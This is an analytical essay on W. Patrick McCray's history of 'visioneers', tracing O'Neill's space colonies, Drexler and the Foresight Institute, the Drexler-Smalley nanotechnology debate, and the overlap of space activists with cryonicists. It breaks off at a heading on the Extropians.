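# W. Patrick McCray on the Foresight Institute and the networks of techno-futurist advocacy

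## Who is McCray, and what does he mean by a "visioneer"?

W. Patrick McCray is an American historian of technology at the University of California, Santa Barbara. His book *The Visioneers* (2013) is about scientists and engineers who, from the 1970s onwards, drew up plans for space colonies and for machines that would build products atom by atom, and who gathered followers around those plans. It also covers the Foresight Institute, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson, then his wife, founded in California in 1986 to promote nanotechnology. The institute's early supporters included space enthusiasts, programmers and people who hoped to extend their lives with technology, and McCray traced how those circles overlapped. It is harder to establish whether the people who now worry about advanced AI came out of the same circles.

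### The historian and his sources

McCray came to history from metallurgy. He earned three degrees in materials science, the last a doctorate from the University of Arizona in 1996 with a dissertation on glassmaking in Renaissance Venice. In *About Me*, he writes that this schooling taught him how research communities function, which helped when he began to interview scientists. He co-directed the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Santa Barbara from 2005 to 2007, and he lists himself as a co-principal investigator for all of its federal funding, about $15 million between 2006 and 2016. His faculty page also lists the 2014 Watson Davis and Helen Miles Davis Prize, which the History of Science Society gave *The Visioneers* for promoting public understanding of the history of science.

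In a review with the same title as the book, *The Visioneers*, Malina called McCray an "embedded historian" because the National Science Foundation paid him to study the social side of a technology the government was promoting. This is a fair caution, but the officials who set up the federal nanotechnology programme had largely ignored Drexler, so a historian on a federal grant had no obvious reason to flatter him.

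McCray visited Foresight's offices in Menlo Park in November 2006 and described the visit in the Center for Nanotechnology in Society's *My Visit to the Foresight Institute*. He looked through about 30 boxes in storage. Most held books or financial records, but he also found material on Foresight's conferences from 1989 onwards and copies of lectures and articles that he would not otherwise have known about. Two packed file drawers held press clippings, going back to 1986, that mentioned nanotechnology, Foresight or Drexler. McCray concluded from them that the public had been reading about nanotechnology long before the government put serious money into it. The clippings support that conclusion, but they are much weaker evidence of what scientists or officials thought of the coverage.

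He began a formal oral history with Peterson on the same trip, and in July 2007 he interviewed James Bennett, a space entrepreneur who had helped to launch Foresight. O'Neill's widow, Tasha, gave him access to her husband's files, and at Stanford he read the letters and journals of Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog* and an early member of Foresight's board. Much of the evidence therefore comes from insiders, some of whom were recalling events from twenty years earlier. It gives a better picture of who knew whom and why people joined than of how outsiders saw them.

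### What counts as visioneering

McCray wanted a new word because he found "futurist" too broad, according to the Technology Liberation Front (2013). In his 2012 essay *California Dreamin'*, he combined "visionary" and "engineer" and set three criteria for a visioneer. Visioneers imagine a technology remaking society as a whole. They also do detailed technical work towards that vision, in the form of designs, calculations and engineering studies. Finally, they promote the idea, seeking money and the attention of the public and policymakers.

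The requirement of technical work excludes futurists who only speculate and promote. Timothy Leary, the psychologist and LSD advocate, had a vision and promoted it, campaigning for space migration, higher intelligence and longer life after he left jail in 1976. But he did little or no engineering, and O'Neill took care to keep his distance. Ordinary engineers don't qualify either, because someone can do superb technical work, such as designing a faster aeroplane, and even promote it hard, without a vision of a changed society.

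Much of the visioneers' technical work was what Drexler called "exploratory engineering," the design of things that physical law allows but present tools cannot make. McCray suggests this may be the best name for what they did. This focus also helps explain why so many of them worked outside the usual system of grants and peer review and relied on donations from entrepreneurs, foundations and curious members of the public.

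### O'Neill, the L5 Society and a student named Drexler

Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who had worked on particle accelerators, is the clearest case. In the mid-1960s he tried and failed to become a NASA scientist-astronaut. In the autumn of 1969 he ran a weekly seminar for his best students and, as McCray tells it, asked them, "is the surface of a planet the right place for an expanding technological civilization?" O'Neill came to think it was not. Lifting people and materials off even a small planet such as Mars takes a great deal of energy, so he proposed building settlements in open space and spinning them to make the people inside feel weight.

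He then did the calculations, which show what McCray means by the engineering half of the word. In *The Colonization of Space*, published in *Physics Today*, O'Neill (1974) described a full-size habitat made of two cylinders, each 32 kilometres long with a radius R of 3,200 metres, turning once every T = 114 seconds. A person standing on the inner wall would feel an acceleration of 4π²R/T², or about 9.7 metres per second squared, nearly the same as gravity on Earth. The first colony would be much smaller, housing 10,000 people and weighing 500,000 tons. All but about 10,000 of those tons would come from the Moon, because bringing a kilogram from there takes less than 5 per cent of the energy needed to bring one from Earth.

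O'Neill put the cost of a space colony at $30.7 billion in 1972 dollars, against $33 billion for the Apollo programme. He wrote that he had aimed his first estimates at the cost of Apollo, and that the need to fit a budget might force a smaller colony. McCray adds that the estimate relied on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's own cost projections. The $30 billion is probably best read as a target that O'Neill designed towards. Even so, he offered an estimate that critics could challenge line by line, which no armchair futurist did.

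A foundation Brand had started gave seed money for a small meeting at Princeton in May 1974, which *The New York Times* covered on its front page. To promote the scheme, O'Neill testified before Congress, appeared on Johnny Carson's and Merv Griffin's television shows, and set it out in full in a prize-winning book, *The High Frontier*.

In 1975 two of O'Neill's readers, Keith Henson and Carolyn Meinel, started the L5 Society in Tucson, Arizona. They named it after the Lagrange point where O'Neill wanted to put his first colony. At Lagrange points, gravitational forces balance so that an object can stay in a roughly stable position. McCray says the society never had more than about 5,000 members, while Brian Doherty, in *Premature Prophets*, a review of *The Visioneers* in Reason, counts 4,000 by 1981. Dozens of pro-space groups together claimed some 40,000 members in 1980, so L5 can have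 supplied at most about an eighth of them. More than two thirds of L5's members were under 35, most were single men, and about 70 per cent had degrees. McCray takes those proportions from Michael Michaud's 1986 history of the movement.

While an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Drexler worked as O'Neill's research assistant. According to Distillations' *A Future without Limits*, he helped O'Neill build a prototype of the mass driver, an electromagnetic catapult for throwing lunar material into space, and later sat on the L5 Society's board. He also published on asteroid mining and solar sails. Solar sails need extremely thin metal films, and thinking about how to make them led him to think about manufacturing in general. By 1981 he was proposing, in a scientific journal, that designed protein molecules could build molecular machines. These machines were many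 orders of magnitude smaller than O'Neill's projects, but Drexler followed O'Neill's method of presenting a sweeping vision, supporting it with calculations, and then writing a popular book.

### The report they argued against

McCray also links the timing of these visions to *The Limits to Growth*, which the Club of Rome, an association of businessmen, politicians and scientists, presented in March 1972. The report used computer models built at MIT to argue that growth in population and industry could not go on, and it set off a debate about whether societies should adopt a steady-state economy and restrict some freedoms. According to *Limits be damned*, Mody's (2013) review of *The Visioneers* in *Nature*, McCray holds that the report goaded O'Neill and Drexler into sketching their plans for a limitless future, which they defined in opposition to it.

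The strongest version of this claim doesn't fit the dates. O'Neill wrote that he began his calculations in 1969, "almost as a joke", three years before the report came out, so he cannot have got the idea from it. By 1974, though, he was plainly writing for people who had heard its message. He opened by calling it orthodox to believe that humanity was close to its ultimate size, and he promised to solve problems such as pollution and crowding "without recourse to repression". Yet he cites the MIT work only once, without attacking it, in a sentence where he hopes for some progress towards zero population growth.

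Drexler fits the claim better. Turney (2013), in *The Visioneers by W. Patrick McCray*, notes that Drexler had already declared an ambition to investigate space colonies when he applied to MIT in 1973, the year after *The Limits to Growth* appeared, and McCray records that he disliked the talk of limits. O'Neill's followers fit it best. Mody, who finds this part of the book especially convincing, describes young people raised on the optimism of the space programme who met talk of scarcity with "visceral aversion" and latched on to O'Neill. *The Limits to Growth* seems to explain O'Neill's audience and how he pitched his case to it better than it explains where his idea came from.

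### Shared texts and a hidden pull

McCray uses the idea of a "textual community" to explain how a few thousand scattered enthusiasts could form a community, and how one of them could shift from space colonies to molecules without leaving it. The idea comes from medieval history, where Brian Stock used it to describe groups in the eleventh and twelfth centuries that rallied around authoritative writings and the people entitled to interpret them. Carolyn Marvin later applied it to the electrical experts of the late nineteenth century. McCray applies it to people who met through newsletters, magazines, email and websites. They read and cited the same small canon, which gave them common reference points, much as an office water cooler gives colleagues a place to talk.

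Brand's 1977 anthology *Space Colonies* shows how a shared text could connect people. It included an interview with O'Neill, under a version of his seminar question, and two pieces by the young Drexler, so anyone who bought it for one also came across the other. Readers had disagreed about the material when Brand first ran it in his magazine *CoEvolution Quarterly*. Some saw space colonies as the next step after the rural commune, while others, who believed that small was beautiful, wrote in horrified. Membership in a textual community is therefore evidence that people knew the same ideas and could find one another, but any claim that they believed the same things needs separate evidence.

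McCray compares such groups to dark matter, which gives off no light but which astronomers infer from its gravitational pull on the galaxies they can see. He suggests that visioneers and their followers similarly surrounded the more visible research at universities and corporations, and influenced what the public imagined technology might do. His best example is SpaceShipOne, which in 2004 made the first privately funded human spaceflight. It used rocket-motor technology from a company that Bennett helped to start, in a private space business that O'Neill's ideas had encouraged.

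McCray's claim about nanotechnology is more modest than the dark matter analogy might suggest. He grants that thousands of researchers would probably be doing the same work if Drexler had never written a word, though they might call it something else or pursue it as more scattered projects. Astronomers can also measure the pull of dark matter, but nobody has measured the effect of a magazine article on a research budget. The drawers of clippings in Menlo Park show that the attention came first, but showing that it influenced funders would take evidence from the funders themselves.

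### Does the concept hold up?

Cyrus Mody suggested the dark-matter analogy to McCray, and the two historians had written together about nanotechnology in 2009. Mody's review is warm, but he complains that McCray applies the concept of the visioneer "asymmetrically", since only people who promise a limitless future qualify. Jay Forrester, whose group at MIT trained the modellers behind *The Limits to Growth*, and the biologist Barry Commoner were also technical experts who took a vision of the future to the public, but McCray does not count them as visioneers.

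Forrester does not fit the wording of the definition. He had the technical work and a picture of society as a whole, but in his picture technology does not remake society. Excluding him for this reason keeps the definition intact but weakens the history. If only opponents of limits can qualify, then the finding that visioneers defined themselves against *The Limits to Growth* is partly a result of choosing whom to study. A comparison with Forrester's circle, which had its own models and its own bestseller, would have shown which habits were specific to technological optimists and which were common to anyone promoting a vision of the future in the 1970s.

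Jon Turney raises a simpler doubt, calling the category fuzzy. Turney thinks O'Neill and Drexler had rather different careers, and wonders how to classify Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of computer interfaces whose ideas are now in daily use. Engelbart's success is less of a problem than it looks, because McCray's definition doesn't require a visioneer to fail. Sand and Schneider (2017), in *Visioneering Socio-Technical Innovations*, want to broaden the concept beyond McCray's elite individuals and study visioneering as something that whole networks do, including journalists and investors. That version seems more useful for the history of Foresight, and McCray's own idea of textual communities goes some way towards it.

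Doherty objects more to McCray's treatment of the people than to the category. He likes the book, and he writes for Reason, a libertarian magazine whose readers might be expected to side with O'Neill. But he says McCray "does not seem inclined to complicate his characters' beliefs". He points out that O'Neill loathed talk of limits, yet life in an early colony would have been far more limited than anything the Club of Rome had in mind for Earth. O'Neill's own figures support this, since his first 10,000 settlers would have shared a pair of cylinders, each a kilometre long and 200 metres across. O'Neill answered that later colonies would be vast and sparsely populated, but the first settlers would not have lived in those.

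McCray's defence is that one must assess these people "in the context of their time, not by the extent of their success". This rule answers the easy complaint that nobody lives at L5. It is a weaker answer to Doherty, because people raised much the same worry at the time. Some of Brand's readers found the artificial idyll too artificial as soon as they saw the drawings. The rule also strengthens Mody's point that McCray describes *The Limits to Growth* as "refuted" by experts but reports equally damaging arguments against O'Neill and Drexler as a dispute between two sides. If historians should judge O'Neill by what a reasonable person could have believed in 1974, they should judge the modellers of 1972 by the same standard.

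## How did the Foresight Institute win support, and why did scientists resist it?

Most of Foresight's early backers worked in computing, while many of its sharpest critics were scientists who worked with molecules. The two groups disagreed about a proposal Drexler first published in 1981.

### Machines that would build machines

In his 1981 paper, Drexler observed that living cells already contain proteins that work as molecular machines. He reasoned that engineers who learned to design proteins could build such machines to order. Those would make a second generation of machines, which could eventually produce "devices and materials to complex atomic specifications". McCray notes that Drexler asked readers to treat his argument like early theoretical work on computers, which had explored what a computer could do without predicting its hardware.

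In 1986 Drexler took the idea to a popular audience in *Engines of Creation*. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023) contrasts "bulk technology", which handles atoms in large groups to make anything from flint tools to silicon chips, with "molecular technology", or "nanotechnology", which would handle them individually. Its central device was the assembler, a programmable machine the size of a protein or smaller that would hold reactive molecules in the right place to bond. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints a passage in which Drexler wrote that the assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm and could therefore move about fifty million times faster, so that a million movements a second would be sluggish.

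Even so, one assembler would be too slow to make anything a person could hold. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a single arm placing a million of them a second would need some 1.6 billion years. Assemblers would therefore have to copy themselves first. To do so, an assembler would need chemicals, energy, a molecular tape carrying instructions and a reader to turn those instructions into movements. Drexler imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to make a copy. If each copy also copied itself, the number of machines would double 36 times in ten hours, from one to about 69 billion.

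The same arithmetic underlies the book's most notorious danger, "grey goo", in which replicating machines escape control and destroy the living world. *Engines* also discussed artificial intelligence, space travel and life extension. It sold more than 100,000 copies, according to Doherty's review in Reason.

### Not another L5

Drexler and Peterson moved to Silicon Valley in 1985 and founded Foresight the following year. Sources differ slightly on who founded it. Mody's review names only Drexler, while a 2004 Foresight Institute press release, *Experts to explore advanced nanotechnology at new conference*, calls Peterson "president and founder". McCray names the couple and says that Bennett helped them launch it. The institute's anniversary account, *1989*, also lists Drexler and Peterson as co-founders and calls Bennett a "founding board member". Some reference works count Bennett as a third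 founder, but it seems safest to describe Drexler and Peterson as the founders and Bennett as an early helper.

Foresight's founders recruited first from the space movement, the community they knew best, but they did not want to repeat the L5 Society. Bennett told McCray that they had drawn lessons from L5 and O'Neill's Space Studies Institute, and that they wanted a non-profit to deal with ideas, less "mass-movement oriented" than L5 had been. This suited nanotechnology because, while a space movement could lobby Congress for a budget, there was no nanotechnology budget to lobby for in 1986. Foresight needed researchers and donors more than chapters.

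Many of the donors came from the software business. John Walker, whose company Autodesk made computer-aided design software, read *Engines* and saw a business opportunity, since anyone designing structures atom by atom would need software. Mitch Kapor, co-founder of the software company Lotus, was another early donor. Bennett remembered the typical donor as a programmer who had made two or three million dollars when his employer went public and would give a few thousand of it. McCray's 2012 essay gives no totals, so it's hard to tell how much Foresight depended on the famous donors and how much on the programmers.

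Peterson explained their enthusiasm by saying that programmers were used to controlling discrete things and loved the idea that "they could do with atoms what you can do with bits". The affinity was also practical, because nobody could build Drexler's devices and his supporters had to model them on computers, some of them at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and NASA's Ames Research Center. The link with computing was also evident when the Association of American Publishers named *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book on building things out of molecules, the year's best book in computer science.

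Personal ties helped too, particularly through Project Xanadu. Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" in 1965, wanted Xanadu to be a worldwide, for-profit network of linked documents. Walker funded it in the late 1980s, and Drexler worked for it as a consultant. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, Drexler argued in *Engines* that linked publishing would let readers see which technical claims critics had refuted and which had survived. He wanted such a network because he was counting on open argument to vindicate him.

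### The 1989 conference and the Feynman prizes

Foresight reached scientists mainly by inviting them to talk about their own work. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle posted an online notice for its first conference, in October 1989. Merkle (1989), in *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, described an invitation-only meeting of about 150 people, with some policymakers and industry representatives among the researchers. The Global Business Network, a consultancy that Brand had helped start in 1987, co-sponsored the conference and supplied business contacts. Stanford's computer science department hosted it. The department's chairman, Nils Nilsson, had sponsored a course that Drexler taught there the year before. The chemical company Du Pont gave money and sent two speakers. An earthquake shortly before the conference forced most of the sessions to move from campus to a Palo Alto hotel.

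The programme, preserved in Foresight Institute's *The First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, has 17 talks, including Drexler's introduction. Eight were about laboratory research or working devices, including protein design, atomic imaging at IBM and quantum transistors at Bell Labs. The other nine covered computing, social consequences and Drexler's own ideas. An economist spoke on economic effects and Merkle on risk. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who wrote a famous warning against self-replicating machines eleven years later, asked what people could do with a trillion processors.

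Foresight used this mixture to connect academic research to exploratory engineering. A protein chemist could present a result that was sound in its own right, and Drexler could describe it as a step towards the assembler. One guest said the meeting had "legitimized, for me, the field of nanotechnology". Foresight's own newsletter collected that comment, so it is not a neutral sample, but the sponsors of the next conference, in 1991, also suggest the approach was working. They included Stanford's department of materials science and a University of Tokyo research centre, according to Foresight Update's *Nanotechnology Conference* (1991).

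The Feynman prizes, which Foresight began awarding in 1993, worked in much the same way. Foresight named them after the physicist Richard Feynman, who had talked in 1959 about arranging atoms one by one, and they rewarded progress towards building atomically precise products with molecular machines. The first went to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), for modelling a tool that would remove single hydrogen atoms, which was plainly part of Drexler's programme. The second, in 1995, went to Nadrian Seeman of New York University for building cubes and other three-dimensional shapes out of DNA. This was first-rate laboratory chemistry, whatever one thought of assemblers. McCray is right to call the prizes a bridge, but a scientist could accept one without accepting the future that Foresight wanted to bring closer.

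### How Drexler lost the scientists

Drexler was already facing scorn in 1991, when an article in *Science* called him "the apostle of nanotechnology" and one critic said the field might as well be called "nanoreligion". That year Calvin Quate, a Stanford engineering professor, told *The New York Times* that Drexler was "too far out" to take seriously. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, McCray (2005) describes two complaints behind the mockery. Some critics thought the machines he proposed would break basic physical laws. Others objected that Drexler, who did no laboratory work, was drawing attention and possibly money away from people who did. According to Foresight's own history, scientists also did not want the public to expect medical miracles they had no idea how to perform, or to blame them for dangers they considered impossible.

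Politicians were more receptive. In June 1992 Drexler testified at a Senate hearing on sustainable technology chaired by Al Gore. He travelled to Washington at his own expense, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*. He argued that building molecule by molecule would be cleaner and more efficient than existing manufacturing. Gore was enthusiastic and knew about Feynman's talk.

By the end of the 1990s, Foresight's conferences had gained the scientific standing that Drexler lacked. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes the November 1998 meeting, where the Nobel laureate Steven Chu gave the keynote and more than 120 of about 300 registered attendees came from academic or government laboratories. In an angry lunchtime speech, Drexler said there was "no controversy" about who was right, because he had asked for technical criticisms and found none that stood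 up. He also called the absence of cryonics from American health policy a "national disgrace", which is unlikely to have won over the chemists. The audience listened politely and nobody argued. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 and attended two earlier Foresight conferences, told the magazine that Drexler was "now almost a bystander".

To explain this failure, McCray wonders in his book whether Drexler took too much from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute bold conjectures, and so misunderstood how scientists behave in practice. The 1998 speech fits that reading well. Drexler treated the lack of a successful refutation as a victory, but most researchers saw no duty to refute a machine that nobody had built and went back to their own experiments.

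### A federal programme without assemblers

Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, turned nanotechnology into a government programme. He organised a workshop in 1997 to compare American research with foreign efforts, and in March 1999 he pitched an initiative of about $500 million to White House officials. Smalley spoke for it in Congress that June. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative at Caltech in January 2000, and Congress approved about $465 million for its first year. In 2003 President Bush signed a law authorising another $3.7 billion over four years.

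The programme defined nanotechnology broadly, as work at scales from 1 to 100 nanometres that exploited the unusual properties of matter at that size, whether or not it involved assemblers. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, blamed scientists and engineers for much of the public's confusion because they used one name for two fields, one that might improve the world and another that might remake or destroy it. Drexler complained that the programme's leaders had dropped Feynman's vision because they feared public worry about its dangers would threaten their funding.

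This explanation has some merit. Joy's warning appeared in *Wired* in April 2000, while the initiative was before Congress, and its supporters could easily imagine a backlash like the one against genetically modified food. But in his 2005 article, McCray found no direct evidence that Joy influenced the congressional debate that summer. Scientists were also already dismissing Drexler in 1991, when there was no large federal programme to protect, which weakens his explanation.

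In *New Dawn Fades?*, the physicist Richard Jones makes a better objection. He likes much of *The Visioneers*, but he thinks its account of how the scientific establishment used Drexler and then dropped him is uncritical, close to Drexler's own version and almost entirely about the United States. Jones argues that people like Smalley and Roco do not run world science, which is fiercely competitive, and that anyone who had made Drexler's ideas work would have become famous whatever Smalley thought. This leaves the question of why no one, anywhere, did.

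Jones admits that he had spent years building his own scientific case against Drexler, and competition is an imperfect test because a project that needs decades of money can fail for lack of a patron. Still, the focus on America seems to leave out important evidence. Japan's trade ministry pledged about $225 million for nanotechnology in 1991, nine years before Clinton's announcement. Japanese laboratories didn't need Smalley's approval, so if American politics had been the main obstacle, Japan would have been a good place to avoid it.

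### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his technical case in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that to control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to manage the surrounding atoms as well as the one it was placing. Its fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off.

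Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and the cell's protein-building ribosomes work without them. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and asked how machines like them could make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his factories would use mechanical devices to bring reactive molecules together, rather than work like enzymes in water. Smalley thought pushing molecules together could never give the control that real chemistry requires.

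McCray concluded that Drexler and Smalley "largely talk[ed] past one another", a judgment Mody quotes with some irritation. This is true of the opening, where Smalley attacked the idea of "fingers", which Drexler disowned. By the end, however, they were debating a real question, whether mechanical positioning can control enough different reactions to build useful things. In a 2016 essay for *Slate*, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology*, McCray described the dispute as a contest over definitions and over "who had the authority to speak on behalf of 'nanotechnology'". That explains why the dispute was so heated. But a good part of that authority depended on who was right about the chemistry, and Mody is justified in wanting a historian to say so.

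Drexler revised his plans, replacing swarms of free-roaming assemblers with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that advanced nanotechnology did not need self-replicating machines. This largely answers the fear of grey goo, but it doesn't answer Smalley's objection, because the desktop factory would still have to do the same chemistry.

Later laboratory work partly supports each side. Chemists can now use a flat surface, instead of the fingers, to line up molecules before they react, as *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* explains. Another group built a simple assembler that makes polymers, and *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* credits Drexler with introducing the concept. These are real advances in controlling matter, though the surface method avoids the need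 for fingers without showing that fingers would work. Both are still very far from a machine that can build almost anything.

### How much did Drexler contribute?

McCray concludes that Drexler's ideas helped introduce the public to nanotechnology and stimulated policymakers' interest in it. In the 2005 article he calls Drexler and his allies the vanguard of a wave that brought government money to more conventional research. Doherty, reading the book, goes further and traces government, corporate and popular enthusiasm "largely" to Drexler.

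The sales of *Engines* and the volume of press coverage make the claim about the public easy to accept. The best evidence for the claim about policymakers comes from Smalley, who had no wish to flatter Drexler. McCray records that in the early 1990s Smalley often referred to Drexler's writings when seeking support for nanotechnology, and in 1999 Smalley said the books had had "a tremendous effect on the field". In 1998 Clinton's science adviser, Neal Lane, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces directly to Drexler.

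McCray gives several reasons why the nanotechnology programme won its budget that had little to do with assemblers. The Cold War had ended and science needed a new justification, Japan and Europe were investing, physics and chemistry had gone through a lean decade, and the grants could be spread across many states. Roco could have made most of these arguments even if *Engines of Creation* had never appeared. Drexler probably made nanotechnology easier to promote, but nothing in McCray's evidence shows that Congress would have refused to fund it without him.

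## How did space activists, cryonicists, Extropians and transhumanists overlap?

In his 2012 essay, McCray writes that "considerable overlap existed" between the promoters of private spaceflight, nanotechnology and life extension, and that some people moved from one cause to another. He has no membership lists to show how large the overlap was. His evidence, and most of what other writers add, is named people who belonged to several groups, a few shared board members, and the magazines and meetings where the groups came across one another. The evidence is strongest for cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of later revival.

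### People who changed causes

Keith Henson, who co-founded the L5 Society, probably moved furthest between these movements. According to Mody, he and his co-founder Carolyn drifted into advocating cryonics and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. By June 1986 he was reviewing books for the newsletter of Alcor, a Californian cryonics organisation. In January 2013 he posted Mody's review of *The Visioneers* to the Extropians' email list under the heading "For your amusement". The review describes him and Carolyn as livestock farmers and Tolkien enthusiasts.

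James Bennett came to Foresight from the rocket business. As a student he took inspiration from O'Neill, the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein and the libertarianism of the New Right. He joined L5 and then Earthport, a plan for a tax-free trade zone around a private launch site near the equator. Later he started a rocket company with Gayle Pergamit and her husband Phil Salin, an admirer of the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. McCray uses backgrounds like Bennett's to argue that Silicon Valley's libertarian zeal for technology began partly in the space movement, well before the internet boom.

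Henson and Bennett were organisers, though, and organisers are most likely to turn up in several movements. Someone who read L5's newsletter for two years and then lost interest would not appear in an oral history.

### What Drexler gave the cryonicists

Just after James Bedford, a 73-year-old former psychology professor, died in January 1967, members of the Cryonics Society of California injected him with an anticoagulant and placed him in a capsule of liquid nitrogen. Fred Chamberlain, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his partner Linda published one of the first manuals for the procedure in 1972 and went on to form Alcor. Freezing damages cells, and McCray says advocates at first offered little explanation of how anyone would undo the damage. They pointed to the pace of progress in medicine and spaceflight and trusted it to continue.

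Robert Ettinger, whose book *The Prospect of Immortality* launched the cryonics movement in the 1960s, had written of repairing cells molecule by molecule if necessary. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, a talk given on 25 May 1985 at the Lake Tahoe Life Extension Festival, Drexler (1985) credited Ettinger with this idea but noted that Ettinger had no numbers and no account of how to achieve it, both of which Drexler offered in the talk.

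He argued that since white blood cells move through tissue and viruses get through cell membranes, a machine of molecular parts should be able to do the same. Inside a cell, it would probe along a damaged protein, read its amino acid sequence and send it to a computer. The computer would identify the protein and look up its proper shape, and the machine would then cut stray bonds and put the pieces back.

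All this would take a lot of computing in a very small space, so Drexler estimated how much would fit. The wires on computer chips were about three microns wide. He proposed mechanical computers that would send signals along carbon rods about three angstroms across, 10,000 times thinner. Shrinking a device by that factor in all three dimensions cuts its volume by a factor of a trillion. By these figures, roughly a million microprocessors would fill a human cell.

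The scheme to repair frozen brains needed assemblers, so Smalley's later objections to assemblers apply to it too. It also needed enough of the brain's structure to survive freezing for the original to be reconstructed. Drexler told people that memory seemed to reside in "fairly robust structures", but no repair machine could restore information that freezing had destroyed.

Alcor's editors had taken up the subject before he spoke. The April 1984 issue of Alcor's *Cryonics* lists an article called "Molecular Engineering" on its contents page. In May 1985 the editors called such engineering "critical to the success of cryonics" and began publishing a three-part technical paper on machines less than a millimetre across. Drexler criticised the paper, and the December 1985 issue, published the year before Foresight was founded, carried its author's irritable reply, with arguments about cellular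 automata and minute antennas.

### Selling cryonics indirectly

At Lake Tahoe, Drexler also explained how he thought nanotechnology could win converts to cryonics. Asking people outright whether they wanted to avoid death met "massive resistance", he said, so he recommended an indirect approach. When he spoke to space enthusiasts, he described molecular machines, left out life extension and asked who would like to join a nanotechnology study group at MIT. He also gave a four-day seminar at MIT, and on the day he set aside for cell repair machines, the conversation turned to freezing damage. By a later retreat in New Hampshire, he reported, the participants were "intellectually convinced immortalists, as a side effect". He advised the cryonicists to let interest in molecular technology spread and then "reap the resulting harvest".

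His audience wanted to hear this, and he gave no count of the converts. But if he was even partly right, some of the overlap came from deliberate recruitment rather than from both causes attracting the same sort of person from the start.

Drexler described his own path in similar terms. At college he looked briefly into cryonics and decided that its supporters were "probably a bunch of crazies". Years later, having concluded that molecular machines could repair frozen tissue, he took Ettinger's book out of the MIT library and decided that they had been right. CASTAC's *Cryonics in the Cradle of Technocivilization*, a post on an anthropology blog, instead traces his introduction to cryonics to L5, where his company included the cryonicist Saul Kent. Both accounts may be partly true. However, the editors of Alcor's *Cryonics* (1986) recalled that a draft of *Engines of Creation* had arrived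 unsolicited from "someone we'd never heard from before", which suggests that L5 had not brought Drexler to their attention.

The cryonicists liked the draft very much. In June 1986 they wrote that no book since Ettinger's had done as much to shape their thinking. The finished book, which introduced nanotechnology to the public, included a chapter on cryonics. Because they expected a first printing of only about 5,000 copies and almost no promotion, they urged members to buy extra copies for friends and anyone they hoped to influence.

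### Boards and membership

McCray says that two scientists, Gerald Feinberg and Marvin Minsky, vocally advocated cryonics while serving on Foresight's board. Feinberg, a Columbia University physicist, had written in *Physics Today* in 1966 about freezing as a way to prolong life. Minsky, the MIT pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote the introduction to *Engines* and later supervised Drexler's doctorate.

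Ralph Merkle, who publicised and spoke at Foresight's first conference, made the scientific case for cryonics in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992). He asked whether known physics and chemistry would allow future medicine to repair frozen tissue. He also sat on the editorial board of Alcor's magazine. Alcor's *Cryonics* (2017) profiled Christine Peterson as a "cryonicist and Foresight Institute Co-Founder", but that was three decades after she helped found Foresight, so the profile isn't evidence of what she thought of cryonics in 1986.

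McCray reports that Alcor's membership tripled between 1987 and 1990, that Californians were the largest group, and that 24 of the 26 people frozen in the United States by 1990 were in California. He does not say how many members Alcor had in 1987, but it was probably not many, because direct publicity had attracted so few. Alcor's editors reported in December 1985 that more than thirty radio shows, half a dozen television shows and hundreds of press articles over about six months had brought in two fully funded members.

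The tripling in membership began the year after *Engines* appeared, but McCray attributes it to a general rise in technological optimism rather than to Drexler's influence. Nobody seems to have asked the new members why they joined. The figure of 24 out of 26 is weaker evidence of local enthusiasm than it looks, because frozen bodies are kept wherever there are storage facilities. Alcor then kept its patients in southern California, and another company, Trans Time, had a facility near San Francisco. A better sign of local enthusiasm is a December 1990 *San Jose Mercury News* feature on "nerds on ice", which included people from the Xanadu software project.

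Signing up with Alcor is strong evidence of commitment, because in 1986 it charged $100,000 to preserve a whole body.

### Leary, *Omni* and the shared newsstand

Timothy Leary had combined these causes a decade earlier in his campaign for space migration, higher intelligence and longer life, and a small Berkeley group called the Network spread his ideas. In October 1976, L5's newsletter ran an item on a seminar promising "mutation, migration, rejuvenation".

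*Omni*, a glossy monthly from the pornographers Bob Guccione and Kathryn Keeton, took the same mixture to a mass audience. It covered space colonies, nanotechnology and cryonics alongside unsceptical articles on the paranormal. According to Mody, McCray argues that its readers strongly resembled the visioneers' followers in being young, male, and fond of gadgets and libertarian politics. Distillations calls the chapter on *Omni* the best in McCray's book and describes the magazine as a forum for many of these groups' discussions. The contents of the January 1993 issue include an "Omni/Alcor immortality contest".

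Amor Mundi's *Futurism As Tinpot Fiefdom* (2013) supports McCray, although it was written by a critic of futurism. The critic read *Omni* avidly throughout high school, remembers getting breathless mailings from O'Neill, and considers the magazine's readership the crucial early futurist subculture. But the critic isn't certain whether news of cryonics came from *Omni* or from Ettinger's appearance on Johnny Carson's television show, and remarks that the movement stayed tiny after all that free press. Because very few of the millions who heard about cryonics signed up, a shared magazine can show where recruits might have come from but not who joined.

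### The Extropians

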